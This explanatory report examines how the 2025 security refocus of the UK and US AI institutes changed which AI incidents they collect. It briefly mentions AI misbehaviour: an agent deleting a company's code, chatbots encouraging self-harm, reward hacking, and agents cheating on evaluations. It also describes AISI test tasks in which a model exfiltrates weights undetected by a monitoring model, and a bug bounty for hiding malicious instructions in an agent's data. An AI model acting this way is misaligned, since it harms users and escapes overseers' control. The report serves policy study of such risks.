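# What the 2025 security refocus of the UK and US AI institutes changed in the AI incidents they collect

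## The two institutes before 2025 and how governments learn of AI incidents

In November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States each set up a government institute to study the risks of advanced AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and put national security first. AISI became the AI Security Institute in February, and US AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Based on the record from 2023 and 2024, neither institute seems to have had a system for collecting reports about harmful AI, so there is little evidence that either country lost one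 in 2025.

### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm or breaks a rule meant to prevent harm. This is close to the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms that qualify under the OECD definition: injury to health (including psychological harm), disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

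AI incidents include chatbot harms, bias failures and misalignment incidents. Chatbot harm is injury to a user through conversation with an AI system. Tommy Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* (2024) cites the case of a chatbot that encouraged a Belgian man to end his own life in 2023. In a bias failure, an AI system treats people worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. For example, the Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that the tax authority's risk-scoring software had treated a childcare-benefit claimant's lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. In a misalignment incident, an AI system pursues its task or a goal in ways its developer or operator did not intend, with no attacker directing it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention a system that accidentally deleted all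 of a company's code.

The Belgian case falls under health, the Dutch one under human rights and the deleted code under property. Misalignment is harder to classify, because an AI agent can overstep its instructions without causing damage. If the event could foreseeably have become an incident, it is a near-miss. Perset and Aranda put near-misses in a separate category, "AI hazards", while Wei and Heim count them as incidents. Under a scheme limited to incidents in the OECD's sense, nobody would have to report an agent that a human stopped before it did harm. Such a scheme could miss most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the safety incidents that staff reported did no harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm.

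The recipient of an incident report is the public body that someone addresses it to and that is supposed to analyse it. A body's remit is the set of subjects its government has told it to work on, regardless of its legal powers. Reports about a subject within an institute's remit can go to another body or to none at all.

### Four ways to find out

A law can require companies to report AI incidents. As of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted such laws for general-purpose AI, and the EU had not yet implemented its own. Legal requirements can produce many reports. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, come from manufacturers that are legally required to file them. But such requirements usually cover only severe outcomes, like deaths and serious injuries, so governments need another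 way to learn of near-misses.

Developers can also disclose incidents voluntarily. That depends on trust, and on whether a company expects trouble for owning up.

The body can also test models itself. Before anyone gets hurt, testers can discover that a model tends to encourage self-harm or deceive its operator, which is an advantage over waiting for reports. But they see only how the model behaves under conditions they chose, so they do not learn of particular cases in which someone was harmed.

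Finally, members of the public can complain, though mostly they don't complain to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem went to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency (people could name more than one). People harmed by a chatbot, if they complain at all, will probably complain to the company that runs it.

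In 2023 and 2024 the two institutes relied mainly on testing:

| Route | AISI (UK) | US AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to report | None | None |
| Voluntary disclosure by developers | General information-sharing planned, with no announced channel for incidents | Access to models agreed with two companies, with no announced channel for incidents |
| Own testing | Yes, a core function | Yes, with access to models under agreements of August 2024 |
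| Public complaints | Floated as something AISI "could" support | No sign of a channel |

### The founding remits

The UK gave AISI a broad remit. The UK Government's November 2023 announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, listed risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The government's fuller founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), named four areas for early testing: dual-use capabilities, meaning help that a model could give to criminals or weapon-makers; societal impacts, including psychological effects, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination; the strength of a system's safeguards; and loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or replicate itself.

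From the start, AISI's remit included testing for chatbot harm, bias and misalignment, but its powers were limited. The government stated that AISI "is not a regulator", would not label any system safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. It gave the institute three functions: testing, research and the voluntary exchange of information.

Officials came closest to proposing an incident intake when they discussed the exchange of information. They wrote that further steps "could include" supporting a clear process for academics and the public to report harms and vulnerabilities in deployed AI systems. This wording did not commit AISI to supporting such a process, and supporting one would not necessarily mean running it. Officials also expected that tests of societal impacts might draw on incident reports, but they did not say who would gather them.

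US AISI initially focused more on technical standards. The government created it to support the work that President Biden's October 2023 executive order had given the Commerce Department, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The institute's goals included advancing the science of AI safety and spreading good practice. Congress had still not put the office into law in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

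The US institute had to negotiate its access to models. In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it would receive major new models before and after public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and for feedback to the companies in collaboration with AISI in London, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Access after release could have helped staff investigate an incident by trying to reproduce the failure on the same model, but NIST did not announce any promise by the companies to report incidents to the institute.

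US AISI was also leaning towards national security well before it was renamed. In November 2024 it set up and chaired a taskforce with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed its fields as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". Bias and harm to chatbot users are not on that list. The 2025 changes had different starting points in the two countries, because the British government had included bias in its institute's founding announcement.

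### Evaluators, regulators and the missing intake

AISI and US AISI were evaluators rather than regulators. Evaluators test models, typically with the cooperation of their developers, and publish or pass on their findings. Regulators have legal authority over developers and, where the law provides for it, can compel them to report incidents, demand documents and punish them for refusing.

An evaluator may still be able to collect incident reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a widely admired voluntary scheme in the United States, depends on a recipient with no power over the people who report. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but it gave the job of running the scheme to NASA, which does not. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the regulator cannot use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions. Wei and Heim credit these protections for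 much of the scheme's success. It has received more than two million reports since 1975.

It is unclear whether such a scheme would work for AI. NASA runs a similar one for railways, and only 23 of 800 US railway companies joined it. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers might be just as reluctant, because they compete hard and already resist sharing details of their models and training data. Most of the reporting systems Wei and Heim reviewed in other industries do not accept reports of both safety incidents and violations of people's rights, so a scheme copied from aviation could easily leave out discrimination. Still, an institute that worked with developers and had no power to fine them could plausibly have run a voluntary scheme.

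There is no sign that either institute became one. AISI's founding document contains only the tentative suggestion about supporting a process, and Shaffer Shane found in 2024 that DSIT, AISI's parent department, lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. In the US, Dixon and Frase wrote in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that there was "not yet a concerted U.S. policy effort" to monitor, document and compile them. White House memoranda did require reports of serious AI incidents to federal agencies, but only from government contractors.

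This is evidence from absence, and it cannot rule out that a developer privately told one of the institutes about a failure. A standing channel for incident reports would be harder to overlook, because it needs a form, an address and some public notice that it exists. People who were studying the subject closely in 2024 wrote as though neither country had one.

US AISI helped design such a form. One of its officials, Mark Latonero, co-chaired the OECD expert group behind Perset, Aranda and Rispal's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), which sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. Other groups collected the incidents themselves. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathered cases from news reports, and volunteers and researchers submitted them to independent projects such as the AI Incident Database. Wei and Heim consider these databases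 a good first step, but find that they often lack the information needed to work out why a system failed.

### Proposals for an intake before 2025

Shaffer Shane's paper was the main British attempt to fill the gap. Verdict's *New report calls for UK government to implement greater AI safety incident monitoring* reported that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, published the paper shortly before the general election of July 2024 in the hope of influencing the next government. Shaffer Shane wrote that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, and that the government should not have to learn of new kinds of harm from the news. He argued that existing regulators would receive some reports but would probably miss the novel harms of the most advanced systems. His examples, which included discrimination, misaligned agents and dangerous advice from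 AI companions and therapists, covered all three kinds of incident.

He recommended that the government first report failures of the AI it uses in public services. It should then ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and build a team in DSIT to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. DSIT would receive the reports, and AISI would only use them as early warnings for its risk assessments. In autumn 2026, the UK was still considering whether to make incident reports compulsory.

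In the United States, the more ambitious proposal was Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have given NIST a year to build a voluntary public database of AI incidents with the government's cybersecurity agency. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers could have reported confirmed or suspected cases. NIST would have decided which ones posed a serious enough risk to include, giving priority to critical infrastructure, potentially catastrophic effects and widely used systems.

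The senators defined a safety incident as an event that raises the risk of physical or psychological harm, or of danger to life, health, property or the environment. This clearly covers chatbot harm, as well as an agent that endangers property, even if someone stops it in time. The definition does not name bias, so a person whom an algorithm wrongly turned down for a loan would have had to argue that the refusal caused psychological harm. The best American plan for an incident database therefore covered bias poorly a year before the US institute changed direction. The Senate referred the bill to a committee on 1 May 2024, the day it was introduced, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2024) lists no later action.

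A more modest House bill got slightly further. Representative Deborah Ross introduced the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) on 20 September 2024, and the House science committee approved it five days later, according to AIP's record of the bill. It would have required NIST to bring together companies, researchers and civil society groups to consider how voluntary reporting might work and whether it would be worth the cost. NIST would have had three years to report to Congress, and the bill ruled out any new enforcement powers. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

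Ross tried again in 2026 with a bill mainly about flaws rather than incidents. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm follows. NIST would have to provide for a national database of flaws. For incidents, it would again convene interested parties to consider a voluntary process, and report to Congress within three years.

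## February 2025: the UK institute drops bias and free speech

The UK refocused its institute on security four months before the United States did. On 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI under both names). His department announced the same day that AISI would not focus on bias, which took bias failures out of its remit. Misalignment incidents stayed in the remit, and chatbot harm did too in practice, though Kyle did not mention it. AISI had no known channel for incident reports before the change, and the government did not create one.

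### What Kyle excluded and what he added

Kyle and his department explained the change in four differently worded texts over ten days. The bluntest is the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which says AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) used almost the same words on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. His written statement to Parliament that day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), was milder, saying that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Unlike the letter, which sounds like it reports a decision, the statement sounds like a description of how AISI already worked.

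Neither wording is a ban, and Kyle did not forbid AISI's staff to pass on bias they notice while testing a model for something else, such as worse treatment of women than of men. But they would find it by accident, and people outside the institute would have little reason to bring them such a case.

Dropping freedom of speech changed less. It had not been on AISI's founding list, which did include disinformation and effects on democracy, and AISI kept working on both. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's running list of its posts, lists a September 2025 study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters and a December 2025 study of how conversational AI persuades people.

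The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed", and to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

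All of this is research and testing. Kyle did not ask AISI to collect reports of crimes that people commit with AI, though *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* does include one figure on such crimes. Reports of AI-generated child abuse images online had quadrupled in a year, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images and works to get them removed. An organisation outside AISI was therefore already receiving reports of this crime.

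### Misalignment stayed in the remit

Someone who read only the press release could have concluded that AISI was dropping misalignment too, because it doesn't mention AI systems causing harm without a criminal or an enemy behind them. All its examples involve people using AI to do harm, by making chemical and biological weapons, hacking, committing fraud or abusing children. Kyle is quoted in it on protecting citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions".

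He did raise this in the other three texts. In Munich, Kyle said that AISI's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He expected new risks from agents that complete tasks with little human instruction, and he called losing control of advanced AI a catastrophe that "must be avoided at all costs". In both the letter and the written statement, he cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to say that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. Kyle told Parliament that "we do not yet know the full extent of these risks" and described AISI as "critical to this mission".

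Misalignment is a risk that comes from a model when nobody is misusing it, so Kyle kept misalignment incidents within AISI's remit. His successors did the same. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament that December, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) described AISI's role as building an evidence base on the risks of "models behaving in unintended ways".

AISI also found more money for this work. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, had £27 million from AISI and its partners and was funding 60 projects. In mid-2026 AISI's *About* page gave seven examples of research areas, and bias was not among them. Three were mainly about misalignment: alignment itself, control (overseeing systems that may be somewhat misaligned) and autonomy (whether systems can copy themselves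 or evade attempts to control them).

### Had AISI "always" focused on security?

In the written statement, Kyle argued that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", which would mean the institute dropped nothing when it was renamed. He was wrong about AISI's first months, but closer to right about the year before the renaming.

AISI's founding remit included bias. It covered both AI security and AI safety, as the UK Government defined them in 2023. Security meant protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt them, damage them or steal information about them. Safety meant understanding and preventing deliberate or accidental harms from AI, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. Under those definitions, most of what Kyle called security in 2025, including weapons, fraud and loss of control, would have counted as safety.

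AISI also acted on the bias part of its remit. It prepared several demonstrations for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and one of the three case studies in its February 2024 write-up was about bias (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Staff repeated an earlier experiment on newer image generators and found that the stereotypes persisted. In some cases the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

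They then designed their own test of whether a language model's career advice would change with a teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. They invented teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, and had the model play each teenager's friend and recommend a career. The advice did change. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested diplomat in 93% of its answers and historian in 4%. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, it suggested diplomat in 13% and historian in 74%.

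This experiment counts against the reason Kyle gave in Munich for leaving bias alone. He said AISI's staff were "not politicians" and that it was not their job to decide what counts as discrimination. He was right that people disagree about when unequal treatment is unfair, but AISI could measure the gap between 93% and 13% without settling that disagreement. It published the numbers for readers to judge. A body that collected incident reports could do much the same by recording who got which answer and leaving the verdict to a regulator or a court.

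Still, the bias work looks small and early. AISI cautioned that the summit demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust research. By February 2024, societal impacts was still one of its four testing areas, but AISI now described that area as how talking to AI systems affects people and what they use the systems for. It planned to build on the bias tests mainly by measuring effects on users' psychology and beliefs. None of the posts that AISI lists between then and the renaming mentions bias in its title or summary. AISI's May 2024 report on its tests of leading models covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, plus safeguards.

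Kyle may have been thinking only of his own time in office. In an ITN television interview, which Brooksl reported, he said he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". He was referring to the work on chemical, biological and radiological risks that he had seen AISI do in his six or seven months as technology secretary. His claim seems fair for that period.

Kyle probably made official a narrowing of AISI's work that had begun about a year earlier. Making it official still mattered because, until February 2025, anyone who wanted AISI to look into discrimination could point to its remit, and the institute could have returned to the subject without asking a minister.

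### Six research domains and no way to report

*Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 6 May 2025, sets out the institute's work under its new name and covers six domains of risk. Real incidents would be useful evidence in all six, but AISI did not describe a way for companies or the public to report them.

| Domain | Incidents it would make relevant | Any way to collect them? |
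|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Hackers using AI to attack infrastructure or businesses | No. AISI tests models and works with the NCSC |
| Dual-use science | People misusing AI that is highly capable at science | Unknown. AISI withheld the details |
| Criminal misuse | Criminals using AI for fraud, embezzlement and other crimes | Not through reports. AISI planned to analyse usage data with developers and police |
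| Autonomous systems | Misalignment incidents, such as an agent doing harm without human oversight | No. AISI runs tests in simulated environments |
| Societal resilience | Unreliable AI output damaging someone's health; interacting agents destabilising a market | Not through reports. AISI planned data collection, interviews and case studies |
| Human influence | Chatbot harms, such as manipulation and emotional dependence | No. AISI runs laboratory studies and surveys |

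The plans for criminal misuse came fairly close to studying real cases. AISI already had a large set of test questions, for example about running an embezzlement scheme without auditors noticing, and used a language model to grade how much help other models gave. It now wanted to work with AI developers and law enforcement to study usage data and find out what criminals really ask for. Usage data could reveal attempts that no victim would report, but it would show little about whether anyone went on to commit the crime, because it consists of what people type.

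AISI borrowed methods from nuclear power and aviation for working out in advance how autonomous systems might fail, but not aviation's confidential reporting scheme. Staff had written 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, while doing a legitimate job and without another AI model detecting it. If this had happened inside a real company, AISI would have depended on the company to tell it. Its staff talked regularly with developers, but about the controls the developers used or planned to use.

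The only submissions AISI invited from the public were attacks. It ran a bug bounty, a contest that rewarded participants for finding flaws by hiding malicious instructions in data that an AI agent might read. This could reveal weaknesses before anyone exploited them, but the failures it uncovered would not be misalignment incidents, because an attacker directs the agent.

Societal resilience, a new domain in 2025, was where AISI came closest to watching for harm as it happened. According to the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, published that July, the team's job was to monitor how people were using advanced AI and to give the government risk assessments. The paper said that chatbots had "influenced young people toward self-harm" and listed four priorities: emotional dependence, overreliance on AI for critical decisions, fraud and crime, and financial instability. A second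 team, on human influence, was also working on chatbot harm after the renaming. It was studying one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots and planned to test whether a model's advice on health or relationships left people better or worse off.

The societal resilience team did plan to build "monitoring systems", meaning data collection, risk indicators and ways of analysing them. This is more like tracking an illness through surveys and statistics than asking doctors to report cases. It may be good at showing that emotional dependence is spreading, but it is less likely to show what a particular chatbot told a particular teenager, or whether the company had ignored earlier warnings. AISI kept the 2023 idea of drawing on usage data, at least for crime, but no longer mentioned incident reports.

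AISI also kept funding outside work on society's ability to cope with AI. In April 2025 it awarded grants of up to £200,000 each to 20 projects on protecting critical infrastructure and systems such as healthcare and financial markets, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. It had announced the programme in 2024, before the renaming.

None of the six domains covers bias. Societal resilience could have, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to concentrate on sectors where people encounter AI that they "cannot necessarily control or consent to", as in the Dutch childcare-benefit case. But discrimination is not among the six examples of large-scale risks given for that domain. The Dutch tax authority's risk-scoring tool might have fallen outside the agenda anyway, since AISI gave weight to risks that the most advanced AI makes worse, and the tool is not at the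 frontier. The founding remit had been wider on this point too, as it included AI built for a single task if the potential for harm was high.

### Two different objections

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI and data affect society, objected mainly to the government cutting bias out of AISI's scope. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

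In the longer version of his statement in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Birtwistle called national security an essential duty of government and fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". But he worried that it was no longer obvious who would handle the harms the government had promised to tackle through AISI, and he found it unclear whether there was still a plan for them.

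Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias "in other places", and he named the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance. He did not explain who would now test the most advanced models for bias, as AISI had done in 2023.

AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, had offered a different defence in the original press release: "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security". This is hard to reconcile with his progress report from a year earlier. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) described AISI's first major project as "the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems". When the government founded AISI, it had explained "sociotechnical" with the example of a system that picks up biases from its training data. Hogarth's report also announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead AISI's work on societal impacts.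 The report's testing plans partly support Hogarth's claim, because they were most specific about chemical, biological and cyber risks, which suggests that security was an early focus alongside others.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation and a frequent critic of the AI industry, had a different objection. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), criticised AISI's partnership with the defence laboratory and did not mention bias. She took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of advanced AI. She argued that using these models for defence could itself endanger national security, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the prospect of AISI investigating such risks, but feared that the models would be declared safe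 too early after superficial checks. She wanted independent evaluation, "insulated from industry partnerships".

Neither Kyle nor Hogarth answered her directly, and what Kyle said in Munich suggests the opposite. He described AISI's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading AI companies, and promised that its testing was "not a barrier to market access". In the press release about the renaming, the UK government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, negotiated by a separate government unit, on using AI in public services and promoting economic growth.

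Khlaaf was writing about military AI, but her objection also applies to incident reports. If a company did confide a failure to AISI, the institute would have a reason to keep it quiet, since it could lose access to the next model if it published the failure.

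## June 2025: the US institute is told to focus on demonstrable security risks

On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security. Unlike Kyle in Britain, he did not rule out any subject by name, but his statement does not mention bias, chatbot users, incident reports, or American AI systems escaping their operators' control. Seven weeks later the White House gave CAISI some work on AI incidents, mostly helping to write guidance for the people who respond to them.

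### Lutnick's six functions

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six functions for CAISI. Two were routine for a part of NIST. CAISI would develop guidelines and voluntary standards, mainly on security, and coordinate with other agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies.

CAISI would also make voluntary agreements with AI developers, as US AISI had done, and lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", but he hinted at its meaning at an awards event in Washington that evening. According to The Georgetown Dish, he said AI safety was "sort of an opinion-based model", whereas the Commerce Department was "the standards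 department".

This resembles Kyle's argument that AISI's staff were not politicians. It has the same weakness, since AISI had already designed tests for bias and for whether a model could copy itself. The words "national security" do more to narrow the evaluations. A tester can show that a chatbot encourages self-harm, but few people would call that a national security risk.

Two more functions are about foreign AI. CAISI would compare American systems with adversaries' systems and track how widely people were adopting foreign ones. It would also look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in the adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways to take control of a system) and "other covert, malicious behavior".

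The last function was to represent the United States abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Lutnick didn't say which rules he meant. The European Union had already adopted a law requiring companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI, so CAISI could have ended up arguing against incident reporting in Europe.

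In the statement, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he said CAISI would make sure AI systems stayed secure by national security standards. The next day, Carvão (2025), a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

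### What he left out

In October 2024, the Biden White House had instructed US AISI, in the national security memorandum NSM-25, to test advanced models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Lutnick kept the first three, in the same order, and left out autonomy.

Under the memorandum, the testers were also to cover risks to civil rights "as appropriate", including discrimination and bias, as well as risks to "the safety of individuals and groups", a phrase broad enough to include harm from chatbots. Lutnick's statement includes none of this. But the 2024 instructions for the institute did not include a channel for incident reports either, so he was not abolishing one.

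Lutnick's strangest omission was not asking CAISI to look for misaligned American models that deceive their own operators. Biden's officials had wanted to know whether the models they tested could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". Lutnick mentioned covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems, next to backdoors, which someone normally plants on purpose. Misalignment can cause an incident without any sabotage, and as easily in an American model as in a Chinese one. CAISI could still study misalignment as a security flaw, since Lutnick did want it to find vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

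| | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded by name | Bias and freedom of speech | Nothing |
| Not mentioned | Chatbot users; a channel for incident reports | Bias; chatbot users; a channel for incident reports |
| Misalignment | Included, as risks "from the models themselves" | Not named; covert malicious behaviour mentioned only for adversaries' systems |

The failure to mention chatbot users did not bar CAISI from studying them. Kyle did not mention them either, and AISI went on to study emotional dependence on chatbots. On paper, CAISI's staff had even more freedom than their British colleagues, because NSM-25 stayed in force until President Trump replaced it in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports the replacement and dismisses NSM-25 as outdated and full of "ideological mandates".

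CAISI does not seem to have used that freedom to work on bias. By spring 2025, NIST had already removed "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners (Smith, 2025, *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*). When CAISI advertised for experts that December, the only project on bias among its examples was "measuring foreign political bias in models". CAISI's work on AI agents, as NIST describes it in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, was largely about how outsiders might attack them.

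CAISI did some work on misalignment. By late 2026 its research blog had a post about AI agents cheating on evaluations, which is a fairly mild form of misalignment.

### The AI Action Plan's provisions on incidents

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a long list of tasks for federal agencies. The plan covers incident response in its part on infrastructure, along with data centres, the power grid and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The section on incident response has three measures, and a nearby section on cybersecurity has a fourth that bears on incidents. The table is based on the full text in AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

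| Measure | Who leads | CAISI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI into the standards, frameworks and equipment of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI | Develops these with the AI and cybersecurity industries |
| Add AI to the government's playbooks for responding to cyber incidents | No lead named; the playbooks belong to the cybersecurity agency, CISA | One of several bodies that agencies' security chiefs would have to consult, as appropriate |
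| Encourage the sharing of information on AI vulnerabilities | Defense, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence | None named |
| Set up a centre for sharing information on AI security threats among critical infrastructure sectors (AI-ISAC) | Homeland Security | Collaborates |

The White House was mainly concerned with cyberattacks and with failures that disrupt essential services. It wanted to limit the damage to "critical services or infrastructure" if AI systems fail, which would include accidents such as an agent wiping a hospital's records by mistake. A chatbot that encouraged one user to harm himself would not fit easily within these concerns, and neither would software that rejected loan applicants because of their race.

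The playbook measure would bring CAISI closest to receiving incident reports. If a federal agency's AI system failed, the agency's security chief might have to consult CAISI, which would then learn of the failure. But this would cover only the government's own incidents, and consulting CAISI during an emergency is different from sending it a report to keep and compare with others. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House wanted CAISI to help collect information, but about foreign AI projects that might affect national security.

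Before either institute changed its name, the United States already had a voluntary channel outside NIST for reporting AI cyber incidents. In January 2025 CISA (2025), part of the Department of Homeland Security, published a playbook explaining how companies and other partners could tell it about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and how it would protect and use the information. The playbook did not provide a way to report models that had misbehaved on their own.

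Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed the plan. He had previously argued that the US government needed a "nervous system" for AI threats, and he looked forward to seeing "this incident visibility and response infrastructure implemented", according to IAPS. That description is generous, because the plan did not require anyone outside government to report anything. In November, the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, called the plan an ambitious foundation but "a high-level blueprint", with gaps in coverage and open questions about who had the authority to carry it out (CNAS, 2025).

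The plan addressed misalignment research better than misalignment incidents. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and said this made advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It told the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and on systems for controlling AI. This restored some of what Lutnick had left out seven weeks earlier, though the stated aim was to make AI dependable enough for national security uses.

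### What NIST did with the task

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, ten months after the plan. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes the two categories that NIST and CAISI proposed to use. An "AI cybersecurity incident" is an attack on an AI system, such as stealing the model or corrupting its training data. An "AI-induced incident" is one in which the system causes harm through misuse or malfunction.

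Their examples of malfunction went well beyond Lutnick's list. They included sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, when it encourages delusions or self-harm, and reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well on its task. The slides therefore covered chatbot harm and misalignment. They didn't mention bias, although the working definition was broad enough to include it, covering any harm from an AI system's development, use or malfunction. They suggested limiting this definition to particular harms, such as those to national security and public safety, and planned to write their recommendations "particularly" for those two. How much chatbot harm would then count depends on the meaning of "public safety", which probably covers a pattern of suicides but might not cover a single one.

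Another speaker, Andrea Brennen of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, did include discrimination. Her organisation had analysed 169 AI incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021. Brennen (2026) said in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that 95% of them did not involve an attacker. The data predate ChatGPT, and attacks are probably less likely than visible failures to reach the news. Even so, guidance written only for attacks would have missed nearly all of these cases, which is a good argument for NIST's second category.

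The workshop was meant to produce guidance for people who respond to incidents. NIST invited developers, security companies and academics to explain what they already did and where existing guidance fell short. The speakers included the head of the AI Incident Database. NIST did not propose to collect reports itself. US guidance asking companies to report AI agents that act without instruction came only in October 2026.

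### Continuity or a change of priorities?

People disagreed from the start about how much Lutnick had changed. In Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the host of the awards event wrote that President Trump was closing the old institute, but the Commerce Department said Lutnick was reforming it.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that lobbies for AI safeguards, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He noted that CAISI would still evaluate models and look for risks in both American and foreign systems. Carson also wanted Congress to give CAISI enough money and authority, so he had a reason to play down the break with the past.

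Other evidence supports his view. Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. The planned name still included "safety". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also predicted that testing and guidance would continue, with a lighter approach to regulation.

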